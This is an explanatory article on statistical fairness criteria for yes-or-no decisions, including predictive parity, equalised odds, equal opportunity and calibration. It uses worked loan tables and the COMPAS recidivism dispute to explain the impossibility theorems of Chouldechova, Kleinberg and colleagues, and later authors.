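# Predictive parity, equalised odds and equal opportunity, and their conflict with the accurate use of extra information

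## What do predictive parity, equalised odds and equal opportunity each require?

Predictive parity, equalised odds and equal opportunity are statistical criteria for judging whether an algorithm treats different groups fairly when it makes yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan, hire an applicant or hold a defendant before trial. To apply a criterion, an auditor divides the people by a trait such as race or sex and checks whether the algorithm's error rates are the same for each group. The criteria count different mistakes, or count them among different people, so an algorithm can pass one and fail another.

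The textbook chapter *Classification* traces close relatives of these criteria to the 1960s and 1970s, when psychologists argued over whether school and employment tests were fair to minorities. Computer scientists later rediscovered them, and in 2016 they became the subject of a public dispute over COMPAS, a commercial score that estimates the chance that a criminal defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black people were nearly twice as likely as white people to be labelled high-risk. Northpointe, the company behind the score, replied that defendants labelled high-risk were equally likely to reoffend in both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, re-examined the Florida records that ProPublica had used and found that both sides had their facts right, since ProPublica had compared defendants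 with the same outcome and Northpointe had compared defendants with the same label.

### A loan decision and its four possible results

Take a lender deciding on loan applications. Each applicant belongs to a group, A. Each has a true outcome, Y, which is 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if not, and which the lender cannot observe in advance. From the application the lender computes a score, R, that rises with the estimated chance of repayment, and it approves everyone whose score exceeds a threshold. The decision, D, is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal. The share of a group that would repay, P(Y = 1 | A = a), is that group's base rate. (The vertical bar means "given that", so this is the probability of repayment given membership of group a.)

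Decision and outcome together give four possible results, and a table that counts them goes by the name of confusion table. Garg, Villasenor and Foggo (2020), in *Fairness Metrics*, made up a small one for two groups, orange and blue:

| | Orange group | Blue group |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, would repay (true positive) | 28 | 8 |
| Refused, would repay (false negative) | 12 | 12 |
| Approved, would default (false positive) | 8 | 4 |
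| Refused, would default (true negative) | 12 | 16 |
| Total | 60 | 40 |

The base rate is 67 percent (40 of 60) for the orange group and 50 percent (20 of 40) for the blue group.

"Positive" means that the algorithm's answer was yes, even if that is bad for the person concerned. In bail and parole, the positive class is usually the people who reoffend, because the tool is built to predict reoffending. A false positive in lending is a loan to someone who will default, while in a bail decision it is the jailing of someone who would not reoffend. *Classification* mentions this reversal as a frequent source of confusion, so it helps to check which outcome a paper calls positive before reading its results.

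### Error rates among people with the same true outcome

One way to measure mistakes is to start from the truth. Among applicants who would repay, what share does the lender approve? That is the true positive rate, P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A = a). It is 28 in 40 for the orange group and 8 in 20 for the blue group, so 0.70 against 0.40. The remaining repayers, whom the lender turns away, make up the false negative rate, which is always one minus the true positive rate. Among applicants who would default, the share who nonetheless get a loan is the false positive rate, P(D = 1 | Y = 0, A = a). The counts give 8 in 20 for orange and 4 in 20 for blue, or 0.40 against 0.20. (The running text of Garg and colleagues' paper has these last two figures the wrong way round.)

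False positive rate parity holds when the groups have equal false positive rates. Equal opportunity holds when they have equal true positive rates, with no condition on false positives. Equalised odds holds when both rates are equal across the groups. The made-up lender fails all three. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) named the last two criteria in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, and explained equal opportunity with the same example of a loan, in which people who will repay should have the same chance of getting the loan whatever their group. Chouldechova's term for equalised odds is "error rate balance".

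### Error rates among people who received the same decision

The other way is to start from the decision. Among approved applicants, the share who repay is the positive predictive value, P(Y = 1 | D = 1, A = a), which computer scientists also call precision. The share who default is the false discovery rate, P(Y = 0 | D = 1, A = a), which is 8 in 36 (0.22) for the orange group and 4 in 12 (0.33) for the blue group. Among refused applicants, the share who would have repaid is the false omission rate, P(Y = 1 | D = 0, A = a), which is 12 in 24 (0.50) for the orange group and 12 in 28 (0.43) for the blue group. One minus the false omission rate is the negative predictive value.

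The two families of rates are easy to confuse because both count the same mistakes. Eight orange applicants got loans and would default. They make up 40 percent of the 20 orange defaulters, which is the false positive rate, and 22 percent of the 36 orange approvals, which is the false discovery rate. In *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments*, Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017) use "procedure error" for the share of mistakes among people with a given true outcome, and "use error" for the share among people with a given prediction, because anyone using a prediction doesn't yet know the outcome.

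Predictive parity, as Chouldechova defined it, holds when the groups have equal positive predictive values at the chosen threshold. Every approved applicant either repays or defaults, so the false discovery rate is one minus the positive predictive value. Predictive parity is therefore equivalent to false discovery rate parity, and *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) states the criterion both ways for this reason. The corresponding condition on refusals is false omission rate parity.

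An algorithm can satisfy equalised odds and still fail predictive parity. Berk and colleagues illustrate this with two invented parole tables, in which "positive" means failing on parole. Of 1,000 women, 500 fail, and the algorithm catches 300 of them; of the 500 who succeed, it wrongly flags 200. The table for men doubles the number who fail, the number caught and the number missed, and keeps the figures for those who succeed the same. The false negative and false positive rates are 0.40 for both sexes, so equalised odds holds. Predictive parity fails because a prediction of failure is wrong for 40 percent of the women who receive it but only 25 percent of the men. False omission rate parity also fails, because a prediction of success is wrong for 40 percent of the women who receive it and 57 percent of the men.

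The loan table can produce the opposite result with one small change. Suppose the lender approves six more blue applicants, all of whom would repay:

| Rate | Computed among | Orange | Blue | Blue after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | those who would repay | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| False positive rate | those who would default | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| False discovery rate | those approved | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
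| False omission rate | those refused | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| Approval rate | everyone | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.45 |

Equal opportunity now holds, and so does predictive parity (28 in 36 and 14 in 18 are the same fraction). Equalised odds still fails, because an orange defaulter is twice as likely to get a loan as a blue one. False omission rate parity fails by more than before.

### Who would care about which rate

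Patty and Penn (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination*, observe that people tend to care about rates that condition on what they themselves know or control. A qualified applicant wants a high true positive rate, because it is the chance that a qualified applicant is approved. In the original table, a blue applicant who would repay has a 40 percent chance of a loan, while an equally reliable orange applicant has a 70 percent chance. Equal opportunity addresses this disparity. An applicant who would default cares about the false positive rate, though whether a higher rate is better for them depends on whether a loan they cannot repay is a benefit. The lender looks at the positive predictive value because it wants to know how many of its approved loans will go bad. If blue loans go bad more often than orange ones, as they do in the original table, the lender has a reason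 to treat blue borrowers differently after approval as well. Patty and Penn make the same point about an employer deciding whom to promote.

So choosing a criterion partly means choosing whose claims count, which is how Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2023) frame it in *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*. Equal opportunity compares only people with Y = 1. This makes sense if a person's claim to a loan comes from repaying it, and much less sense if the claim comes from something else, such as need.

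Which errors to check also depends on whether a yes helps or hurts the person. In *Aequitas*, a toolkit for auditing algorithms, Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues (2018) advise auditors to look at false positives (the false discovery and false positive rates) when the decision punishes people, and at false negatives (the false omission and false negative rates) when it assists them. They audited a model for a large US city that picked 150 people out of roughly 400,000 for help in staying out of the criminal justice system. Because the programme offered help, they checked the people it missed, and found a false omission rate of 5.6 percent for African Americans against 3.5 percent for white people. They were right to set aside the false negative rate as unsuitable for so small a programme, because about 4.4 percent of the pool, some 17,600 people, would return to the system, and even a perfect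 choice of 150 would miss more than 99 percent of them. But the false omission rate has a weakness here too. Because nearly everybody in every group goes without help, the share of unhelped people who reoffend is almost exactly the group's base rate. The gap the audit found is therefore mostly a difference in reoffending rates, and choosing a different 150 people could not have closed it.

### Calibration, separation and sufficiency

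The criteria so far apply to decisions, but most algorithms first produce a score, and scores can be judged by a criterion of their own. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, define calibration within groups, which requires that among the members of each group who receive score p, a share p have the positive outcome, or P(Y = 1 | R = p, A = a) = p. Suppose that 80 percent of orange applicants with a score of 0.8 repay, but only 60 percent of blue ones do. A lender who noticed this would have reason to interpret the same score differently for each group, and calibration removes that reason. Chouldechova uses a slightly weaker version, in which the share with the positive outcome at each score must be the same across groups but need not equal the score. Relabelling each score with the share who repay turns the weaker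 version into the stronger.

Although calibration resembles predictive parity applied to scores, a calibrated score can still violate predictive parity once the lender sets a threshold. Suppose the lender approves everyone above 0.5, and the only scores in that range are 0.6 and 0.9. In both groups, 60 percent of applicants who score 0.6 repay, as do 90 percent of those who score 0.9. If the approved orange applicants divide evenly between the two scores, 75 percent of them repay. If nine in ten of the approved blue applicants score 0.6, only 63 percent of them repay. The positive predictive value is an average over everyone approved, so it depends on how far above the threshold their scores are.

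These criteria can be grouped under two broader conditions, separation and sufficiency. A score R satisfies separation if, once the true outcome Y is known, the group A gives no further information about the score (R is independent of A given Y). It satisfies sufficiency if, once the score is known, the group gives no further information about the outcome (Y is independent of A given R). For a yes-or-no decision, separation is the same as equalised odds, and sufficiency means that both the positive and the negative predictive values are equal across groups. Equal opportunity requires only the equal true positive rates from separation, and predictive parity requires only the equal positive predictive values from sufficiency. For scores, calibration within groups implies sufficiency, and any score that satisfies sufficiency can be relabelled so that it is calibrated within groups.

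If a score satisfies separation, so does every decision made by applying a single threshold to it, but sufficiency can be lost at the threshold, as the example of the 0.6s and 0.9s shows. Ordinary training often produces sufficiency without any fairness condition. *Classification* describes an off-the-shelf model, trained without one, that predicts income from census data for California, Texas and Florida. Its scores were close to calibrated for the three largest racial groups. A developer whose score is calibrated for every group may therefore have done little more than train the model competently. The developer usually cannot add separation afterwards without losing sufficiency, because an imperfect score cannot satisfy both when base rates differ.

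The term "predictive parity" is used in two senses. Chouldechova uses it for equality of positive predictive values alone, as do Garg and colleagues. Patty and Penn reserve it for equality of both positive and negative predictive values, and *From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions* (2018) reports that authors often combine the two under this name. Berk and colleagues call the double condition "conditional use accuracy equality". *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) calls the half that concerns refusals "negative predictive parity", which is the same as false omission rate parity. The altered loan table satisfies predictive parity in the narrow sense but not in the broad one. Only the narrow sense is equivalent to equal false discovery rates.

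### The original case for equalised odds

Hardt and colleagues wanted to replace two older ideas. The first was to hide the group from the algorithm, which they thought ineffective because an algorithm can often infer a hidden attribute, such as race, from features that correlate with it. The second was demographic parity (or statistical parity), which requires the same approval rate in every group, P(D = 1 | A = 0) = P(D = 1 | A = 1), regardless of who would repay.

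Hardt and colleagues had two objections to demographic parity, both of which they credited to earlier work by Dwork and colleagues. First, it does not guarantee fairness. A lender could choose carefully among orange applicants and more or less at random among blue ones, and still satisfy demographic parity by approving the same percentage of each group. This can happen without malice, since a lender with few past records of blue borrowers will choose badly among them anyway. Second, demographic parity can rule out accurate decisions. A lender who somehow knew exactly who would repay would approve 67 percent of the orange group and 50 percent of the blue group, and so would fail demographic parity. The same lender would satisfy equalised odds, as a perfect predictor always does, because the true positive rate would be 1 and the false positive rate 0 in both groups. Hardt and colleagues concluded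 that their criterion is aligned with accuracy, and they expected it to reward lenders for gathering better data.

They also measured what each rule would cost a lender, using 301,536 credit scores from 2003 and assuming that a loan is profitable only if the borrower has at least an 82 percent chance of not defaulting. A single threshold for all races earned 99.3 percent of the maximum profit, equal opportunity 92.8 percent, equalised odds 80.2 percent and demographic parity 69.8 percent. Equal opportunity therefore gave up much less profit than equalised odds, and less than a quarter of what demographic parity gave up. These figures come from one data set and one assumed break-even point.

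The argument from the perfect predictor is a sound objection to demographic parity, but it doesn't favour equalised odds over predictive parity, because a lender who makes no mistakes has a false discovery rate of zero in every group and so satisfies predictive parity too. No lender predicts perfectly, and the argument doesn't show how equalised odds treats a score that is good for one group and mediocre for another. The loss of a fifth of the profit in the credit data hints that this treatment may be costly.

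Demographic parity has the practical advantage that an auditor can check it without knowing any true outcomes. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) gives this as the reason why many legal and professional frameworks have adopted it. The loan table assumes knowledge of what refused applicants would have done, but a lender normally learns only how its own borrowers behave. It can therefore compute the false discovery rate, but not the true positive rate or the false omission rate. Outcome data can also be wrong or biased, as when arrests are used to measure crime, and this affects every criterion that conditions on outcomes. Hardt and colleagues accept this and ask for scrutiny of how the outcome data were produced.

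### What "oblivious" measures leave out

All the criteria above are what Hardt and colleagues call oblivious, meaning that they depend only on the joint statistics of the group, the true outcome, and the decision or score. They don't use the features that went into the score or the way the algorithm combined them. With two groups and a yes-or-no decision, the eight counts in the loan table are all the information they use. Being oblivious makes the criteria easy to apply to a secret commercial score, but it also limits what they can establish. Hardt and colleagues demonstrated this limit by constructing two situations that no oblivious test can tell apart.

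In the first, the lender knows two things about each applicant: a stand-in for the group, such as the language spoken at home, and a financial record. The record is related to the group only through repayment, so among people who would repay, both groups have similar records. Repayment rates differ between the groups, so the most accurate score combines the record with a bonus or penalty for group membership, which looks like profiling. The record on its own satisfies equalised odds and seems the fair thing to use.

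In the second situation, the lender knows only the applicant's wealth, and the chance of repayment depends only on wealth. One group is richer on average. The most accurate score is wealth itself, which does not seem to discriminate by group but fails equalised odds. To satisfy the criterion, the lender must lower the scores of the richer group and raise those of the poorer group, which the paper calls "corrective discrimination".

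Hardt and colleagues chose the probabilities so that the group, the outcome, the most accurate score and the equalised-odds score have the same joint distribution in both situations. Any oblivious test must therefore give the same result for the most accurate score in both, even though in one the score penalises people for their group and in the other it only measures their wealth. For this reason, they treat a failed test as a reason to investigate further, not as proof of unfairness, and say that passing does not prove fairness either. An oblivious test also cannot show how much a lender knew, because a lender with little information on its blue applicants and a lender with full files that it never read can produce the same eight counts.

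## Why can calibration and equal error rates not hold together?

The 2016 dispute over COMPAS centred on eight counts like those in the loan table. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how the reporters produced these counts. They obtained the scores of people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, kept those assessed before trial, and matched them by name and date of birth to court and jail records. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and Northpointe labels them low (1 to 4), medium (5 to 7) or high (8 to 10). ProPublica treated medium and high scores as predictions of reoffending. It counted defendants as reoffenders if they were arrested again within two years, excluding traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date, so the base rate here is a rate of rearrest.

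| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-risk label, reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |
| Low-risk label, reoffended | 532 | 461 |
| Higher-risk label, did not reoffend | 805 | 349 |
| Low-risk label, did not reoffend | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica called COMPAS biased because black defendants had a higher false positive rate and white defendants had a higher false negative rate. Northpointe defended the score by citing its positive predictive values, which are close for the two groups even on ProPublica's own counts. Chouldechova found that COMPAS satisfies predictive parity at every cutoff of 4 or above. ProPublica replied that Northpointe had taken the point of view of its customers, mainly judges, and that the score looks very different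 to a defendant wrongly classed as a future criminal. COMPAS placed 59 percent of black defendants in the higher-risk category, compared with 35 percent of white defendants.

The criminologists Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp also defended the score. In *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a rejoinder published in September 2016, they made five complaints about ProPublica's analysis. They said it tested the score on defendants awaiting trial, although Northpointe had developed it for people under supervision after their cases were decided. They also said it merged three risk categories into two, treated a difference in average scores as bias, ignored the established standards for detecting bias in tests, and overstated weak statistical results. The complaint about pretrial defendants has limited force, because Broward County did use the score mainly to decide whom to release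 before trial. Merging the categories doesn't explain away the gap in error rates either. When ProPublica counted only the "high" label as a prediction of reoffending, black defendants were three times as likely as white ones to receive it wrongly.

The complaint about standards matters more because it concerns what counts as bias in a score. In educational and psychological testing, a test is free of predictive bias if a given score predicts the same outcome in every group. Flores and colleagues applied this standard to 5,278 black and white defendants from ProPublica's data. Among those labelled low-risk, 29 percent of white and 35 percent of black defendants were rearrested. The figures were 53 and 56 percent for the medium label, and 73 and 75 percent for the high one. COMPAS was therefore roughly calibrated across the two groups, though black defendants had a higher rearrest rate at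 every label. The base rates of rearrest were 39 percent for white and 52 percent for black defendants. Flores and colleagues argued that such a difference reflects the behaviour of defendants and of the justice system, not bias in the assessment.

### How the base rate ties the error rates together

Chouldechova showed that the two sides' figures are linked by simple arithmetic. Take a group of N people with base rate p. Np of them have a positive outcome, and the algorithm flags a share 1 − FNR of these, where FNR is the false negative rate. That makes Np(1 − FNR) true positives. Let PPV be the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who are true positives. Each true positive then comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives on average. Multiplying the two gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the N(1 − p) people with a negative outcome gives the false positive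 rate, FPR:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

The identity only rearranges the four counts in a confusion table, so it holds for any yes-or-no decision, whether a judge or an algorithm made it. For COMPAS it gives:

| Factor | Black defendants | White defendants | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| p / (1 − p) | 1.06 | 0.65 | 1.63 |
| (1 − PPV) / PPV | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| 1 − FNR | 0.72 | 0.52 | 1.38 |
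| FPR (the product) | 0.45 | 0.23 | 1.91 |

The difference in base rates contributes most to the gap in false positive rates. If a better version of COMPAS gave white defendants the same positive predictive value as black defendants (63 percent) and the same false negative rate (28 percent), the false positive rates would still be 45 percent for black defendants and 27 percent for white ones. If instead both groups had the error rates of black defendants, a higher-risk label would be correct for 63 percent of the black defendants who received it but only 51 percent of the white ones. This would resolve ProPublica's complaint, but Northpointe's critics could fairly say that the label overstated the danger from white defendants.

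The same arithmetic explains why the orange false positive rate in the altered loan table had to be exactly double the blue one (0.40 against 0.20). Both groups had a true positive rate of 0.70 and the same positive predictive value, so their false positive rates could differ only through the ratio of repayers to defaulters. That ratio was two to one in the orange group and one to one in the blue group.

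When base rates differ, predictive parity and equalised odds cannot both hold unless nobody is wrongly flagged in either group. In that case, the positive predictive value is 1 and the false positive rate is 0 for both groups, and the false negative rates can be equal at any level. For example, a lender satisfies both criteria if it approves only applicants who are certain to repay and approves the same fraction of good borrowers in each group, even if it turns many good borrowers away. This exception disappears if the negative predictive values must also be equal.

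The identity also helps in judging the effect of an error in the data behind the dispute. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake in how ProPublica put its data set together had raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 percent. The mistake hardly affects the false positive and false negative rates, because each is calculated among people with the same outcome, but it does affect the predictive values. If the overall error rates stay as ProPublica reported them, the identity implies that the correction lowers the positive predictive value from 61 percent to about 52 percent. The criteria still conflict if the two groups' corrected base rates still differ.

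How much a gap in error rates matters depends on what happens to the people labelled high-risk. Chouldechova considered a policy under which high-risk defendants get the maximum penalty and everyone else gets the minimum. Among people who would not reoffend, the groups' expected penalties differ by the gap in false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the maximum and minimum penalties. If those penalties are one year apart, ProPublica's error rates imply that a black defendant who would not reoffend could expect a penalty about two and a half months longer than a white defendant who would not reoffend.

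### The theorem for scores

Chouldechova's result concerns decisions made at a cutoff, and Kleinberg and colleagues proved a corresponding theorem for the scores themselves. They required calibration within groups and two other conditions. *Balance for the positive class* requires that people whose true outcome is positive have the same average score in both groups. *Balance for the negative class* requires the same of people whose true outcome is negative. Both are weaker than separation, which requires the whole distribution of scores to match, not just the average, so a proof that they conflict with calibration also shows that separation conflicts with it.

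The model makes very few assumptions. There are two groups, and each person has a set of observed features. For each set of features, the scoring procedure is given the exact share of people who have a positive outcome, and it may assign scores in any way, including at random. More training data would therefore not remove the conflict, and neither would replacing the algorithm with a human expert.

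The proof starts from calibration. If ten people in a group have a score of 0.7, their scores add up to 7, and calibration means that seven of them have a positive outcome. The same holds at every other score, so the scores of the whole group add up to the number of its members with a positive outcome. Dividing by the size of the group, the average score equals the base rate p. Now let x be the average score of members with a negative outcome and y the average score of those with a positive outcome. The group's average is a weighted mix of the two, which gives

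(1 − p)x + py = p, and therefore (1 − p)x = p(1 − y).

Ideally x would be 0 and y would be 1, so x measures how much too high scores are for people with a negative outcome, and 1 − y measures how much too low they are for people with a positive one. On a graph with x on the horizontal axis and 1 − y on the vertical axis, every calibrated score for a group with base rate p lies on the straight line through the origin with slope (1 − p)/p. The slope is 1/2 for the orange group, whose base rate is two-thirds, and 1 for the blue group, whose base rate is one-half.

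The balance conditions require both groups to have the same x and the same y, so both groups must be at a point where their lines meet. The two lines have different slopes and both pass through the point x = 0, y = 1, so they meet only there. Since no score is below 0 or above 1, everyone with a negative outcome must then have a score of exactly 0 and everyone with a positive outcome a score of exactly 1, which means the score predicts perfectly.

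When base rates differ, then, no real score can both be calibrated and have equal error rates. If the lender's scores are calibrated and repayers average 0.8 in both groups, orange defaulters must average 0.4 and blue defaulters 0.2. With the base rates in the COMPAS data, a calibrated score that gave reoffenders of both races the same average would give black non-reoffenders an average 1.63 times that of white non-reoffenders. Better prediction lowers both non-reoffender averages and narrows the absolute gap between them, but the ratio stays at 1.63 until prediction is perfect.

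The argument applies outside criminal justice and does not assume prejudice. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a disease that more women than men carry. Any test that estimates a person's chance of being a carrier must give estimates that are systematically off for one sex, or that differ on average between healthy women and healthy men, or that differ on average between female and male carriers.

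All three conditions can hold together if prediction is perfect or if the groups have equal base rates. Equal base rates put both groups on the same line, though they can still be at different points on it. A score can then satisfy all three conditions by giving everybody the base rate, but it is useless for telling people apart. Kleinberg and colleagues showed that a more informative score satisfying the conditions exists exactly when some informative calibrated score favours one group (or neither) and another favours the other group (or neither), where favouring a group means giving its positive members a higher average. Using the first score for a random selection of people and the second for the rest can then make the averages equal. Unless the most accurate score already satisfies the balance conditions, every score that does is less accurate.

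### What the theorem allows

The theorem is often summarised as saying that a calibrated score cannot have equal error rates, which is slightly too strong. It can have equal error rates at one particular cutoff. Suppose that two groups each have 100 applicants and that a lender approves everyone with a score above 0.5:

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay / would default | 50 / 50 | 60 / 40 |
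| Approved: would repay / would default | 40 / 10 | 48 / 8 |
| Score of everyone approved | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Refused: would repay / would default | 10 / 40 | 12 / 32 |
| Score of everyone refused | 0.20 | 0.27 |

Each score equals the share of its holders who would repay, so calibration within groups holds. The true positive rate is 0.80 and the false positive rate is 0.20 in both groups, so equalised odds also holds, although the base rates differ and prediction is far from perfect. Predictive parity fails, because 80 percent of approved applicants repay in the first group and 86 percent in the second. Both balance conditions also fail. At a cutoff of 0.83, equalised odds fails as well, because nobody in the first group gets a loan. The theorem does rule out a calibrated score with equal error rates at *every* cutoff, because such a score would also meet the balance conditions.

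It might seem that the conflict would go away if the conditions only had to hold approximately. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that it does not. If the three conditions hold to within a relative error of ε, then either the base rates differ by no more than f(ε), or the average score of people with a positive outcome is at least 1 − f(ε) in both groups, where

f(ε) = √ε × max(1, 3√ε + 3/4).

For an error of 1 percent, f(ε) is about 0.105. The base rates in ProPublica's data differ by 12 percentage points, so a score that met all three conditions to within 1 percent would have to give reoffenders an average of at least 0.895. No recidivism score comes near that. For an error of 5 percent, f(ε) is about 0.32, and the theorem places no restriction on groups whose base rates are 12 points apart. The theorem shows that the conflict weakens gradually as the conditions are relaxed, but its formula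 is too loose for a designer to predict how much disparity to expect. The equation for the two lines is more useful for this because it gives exact figures for any calibrated score.

### One equal cost is possible, but not two

Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, used the same graph to study how much of equalised odds can be kept if calibration is required. They call x the generalised false positive rate and 1 − y the generalised false negative rate, because these become the ordinary rates when every score is 0 or 1. They then define a cost for each group, ax + b(1 − y), where the weights a and b are non-negative, not both zero, and may differ between groups. With a = 1 and b = 0, the cost is the generalised false positive rate. Giving weight to both terms suits a case such as medical diagnosis, where false alarms and missed illnesses both do harm.

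Calibration is compatible with equalising one such cost across groups. Along each group's line, the cost rises steadily from zero at perfect prediction to a maximum where everybody in the group gets the base rate as their score. If one group's cost is higher and nobody can predict its outcomes better, the costs can be equalised only by moving the other group up its line. Pleiss and colleagues do this by withholding information about some of that group's members. This fails if the first group's cost is above the other group's maximum, as it was in their COMPAS data. There, a calibrated score could not equalise even the generalised false positive rate unless someone could predict black defendants' outcomes better.

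When two groups have different base rates, calibrated predictions can't make two different costs equal across the groups unless prediction is perfect. A group's distance from the origin fixes its position on its calibrated line. Making one cost equal fixes the ratio between the two groups' distances, and making a different cost equal fixes a different ratio. Both ratios can hold only if both distances are zero, which means perfect prediction. Equalised odds is the special case in which the two costs are the generalised false positive and false negative rates, so this theorem includes the one by Kleinberg and colleagues. It also rules out compromises, such as requiring equal false positive rates together with an equal weighted total of both kinds of error.

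The theorem requires two different costs, and Pleiss and colleagues count costs as identical if one is equal across the groups whenever the other is. This definition supports the theorem only if it is applied to calibrated scores. For example, one cost could be (1 − p)x, the excess score of negative people averaged over the whole group, and the other p(1 − y), the missing score of positive people averaged the same way. Calibration makes these two costs equal within each group, so equalising one across groups also equalises the other, and an imperfect score can do both. The theorem therefore allows equal errors *per member of the group* but rules out equal errors per person with a given outcome.

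Pleiss and colleagues also prove an approximate version, in which small violations of calibration and of equal costs imply small error rates. Its constant is 16M³D⁴, where M is the largest coefficient in the equations and D is their common denominator. Even with M = 1 and D = 10, the constant is 160,000, which makes the bound too loose to be useful at ordinary levels of error. They do not present it as a tight bound.

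### When disparities follow at every cutoff

The example with 100 applicants in each group shows that calibration alone does not produce unequal error rates at a given cutoff. Camp (2025), in *Algorithmic fairness with monotone likelihood ratios*, identifies an extra condition under which it does. The result rests on two assumptions about the score, besides unequal base rates:

- The score is *monotonically calibrated*. People with the same score have the same chance of a positive outcome whatever their group, and that chance rises with the score. The score need not equal the chance, so the 1-to-10 scale of COMPAS qualifies.
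- The two groups' scores have a *monotone likelihood ratio*. At each score, divide the density of one group by the density of the other (roughly, the share of each group found there). The ratio must never fall as the score rises, so that the higher the score, the more one group predominates.

Under these assumptions, any single cutoff that leaves some people from each group on both sides gives the group with the higher base rate a higher rate of positive decisions, a higher false positive rate and a lower false negative rate. That group's positive predictive value is at least as high as the other group's, and its negative predictive value is no higher. Demographic parity, equal opportunity and equal false positive rates therefore each fail on their own, whereas the earlier theorems show only that certain combinations fail. Predictive parity can hold, but only if the likelihood ratio or the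 chance of a positive outcome is constant above the cutoff.

Camp also proves how large some of the disparities must be. Write P for the group with the higher base rate and Q for the other. At every cutoff, at least one of these inequalities holds:

- FNR(Q) / FNR(P) ≥ base rate of P / base rate of Q
- FPR(P) / FPR(Q) ≥ (1 − base rate of Q) / (1 − base rate of P)

At least one of the two inequalities holds because the density curves of the two groups' scores cross only once. Scores below the crossing are more common in group Q, and scores above it are more common in group P. If the cutoff is below the crossing, people with a positive outcome whom the algorithm misses make up a larger share of group Q than of group P. Dividing each share by the group's base rate gives the false negative rates, and so the first inequality. If the cutoff is above the crossing, the same reasoning applied to people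 wrongly flagged gives the second. If the cutoff is at the crossing, both inequalities hold.

COMPAS approximately fits the assumptions, since its scores are roughly calibrated and the ratio of black to white defendants rises with the score. On ProPublica's counts, the lower bounds are 1.31 for the ratio of false negative rates and 1.25 for the ratio of false positive rates. The actual ratios are 1.70 and 1.91, so both inequalities hold by a wide margin. Camp had expected both to hold because the two groups' densities are about equal at a score of 5, ProPublica's cutoff. For another pair of groups with closer base rates, the bounds could guarantee much smaller gaps, and they become trivial when the base rates are equal.

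Camp notes that some popular auditing toolkits recommend a ratio of between 80 and 125 percent for two groups' error rates, a range borrowed from American law on disparate impact. Suppose a lender's score meets Camp's assumptions and the groups have the base rates of the orange and blue applicants. The false negative rates must then differ by a factor of at least 1.33, or the false positive rates by a factor of at least 1.5. A lender that used one cutoff for everybody would fail the audit wherever it set the cutoff, and failing would not be evidence that it had done anything wrong.

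Camp cites work by Gaebler and Goel, who found that scores had a monotone likelihood ratio in models of reoffending, loan repayment, police searches and law school admissions. An auditor can check this condition directly, because it concerns the model's own scores, not people's unobservable true risk. It fails in the example with 100 applicants in each group. Scores of 0.20 and 0.80 occur only in the first group and scores of 0.27 and 0.86 only in the second, so neither group's share of applicants rises steadily with the score.

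Camp doubts that error rates are a good measure of fairness in such settings, and gives the example of an imaginary county. Its defendants are those of Broward County, except that the police also arrest many more black residents for minor offences. These additional defendants are low-risk and mostly do not reoffend, so they increase the number of black defendants correctly labelled low-risk. On ProPublica's counts, about 1,640 such arrests would lower the false positive rate for black defendants to the rate for white defendants. The score would treat each of the original defendants exactly as before, and unjust policing would have made the rates equal. The example is a good reason not to treat equal false positive rates as a sign of fair treatment. It is a weaker reason to ignore unequal rates, since a badly built score could still cause a gap.

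### Longer lists of criteria

Each of these theorems concerns a particular combination of criteria. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, ask whether a different list of criteria could avoid the conflict. For scores, they start from independence (the same distribution of scores in both groups, which is demographic parity for scores), separation and sufficiency. When base rates differ, any two of these criteria conflict. A score that satisfies both independence and separation carries no information about the outcome, one that satisfies both separation and sufficiency must predict perfectly, and no score satisfies both independence and sufficiency.

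Their argument for separation and sufficiency gives a more intuitive reason for the theorem by Kleinberg and colleagues. Suppose that positive people have an average score of y in both groups and negative people have an average score of x in both. The groups' overall averages can then differ only because one group has a higher base rate, meaning a larger share of positive members. Each extra percentage point of base rate adds y − x percentage points to the average score. But calibration requires the average score to equal the base rate, so each extra point of base rate must add a full point to the average. This means y − x = 1, and because scores lie between 0 and 1, y must be 1 and x must be 0. The argument uses only the group averages, not calibration at individual scores. It also works if the average score differs from the base rate, as long as the difference is the same in both groups,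 a generalisation that Matsui Smola and Smola credit to Stewart and colleagues (2024).

The theorem that gives the paper its name is a separate result about two groups whose features have different distributions. It covers criteria that each compare the groups' averages of some quantity computed from those features. An approval rate is such an average, with 1 for each person approved and 0 for each person refused. If a model satisfies every criterion on a finite list, it always violates some other criterion of this type.

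To prove this, Matsui Smola and Smola use a standard characteristic kernel to represent each group's distribution as a point in an infinite-dimensional space, with different distributions at different points. The arrow from one group's point to the other's represents the difference between the groups. Each criterion is a direction in this space, and it holds exactly when that direction is at right angles to the arrow. If a model satisfies every criterion on the list, the arrow is at right angles to all of their directions. But because the groups still differ, the arrow has some length and can't be at right angles to itself, so the criterion given by its own direction fails. For example, two groups could have the same average age and income but differ in how widely their ages are spread.

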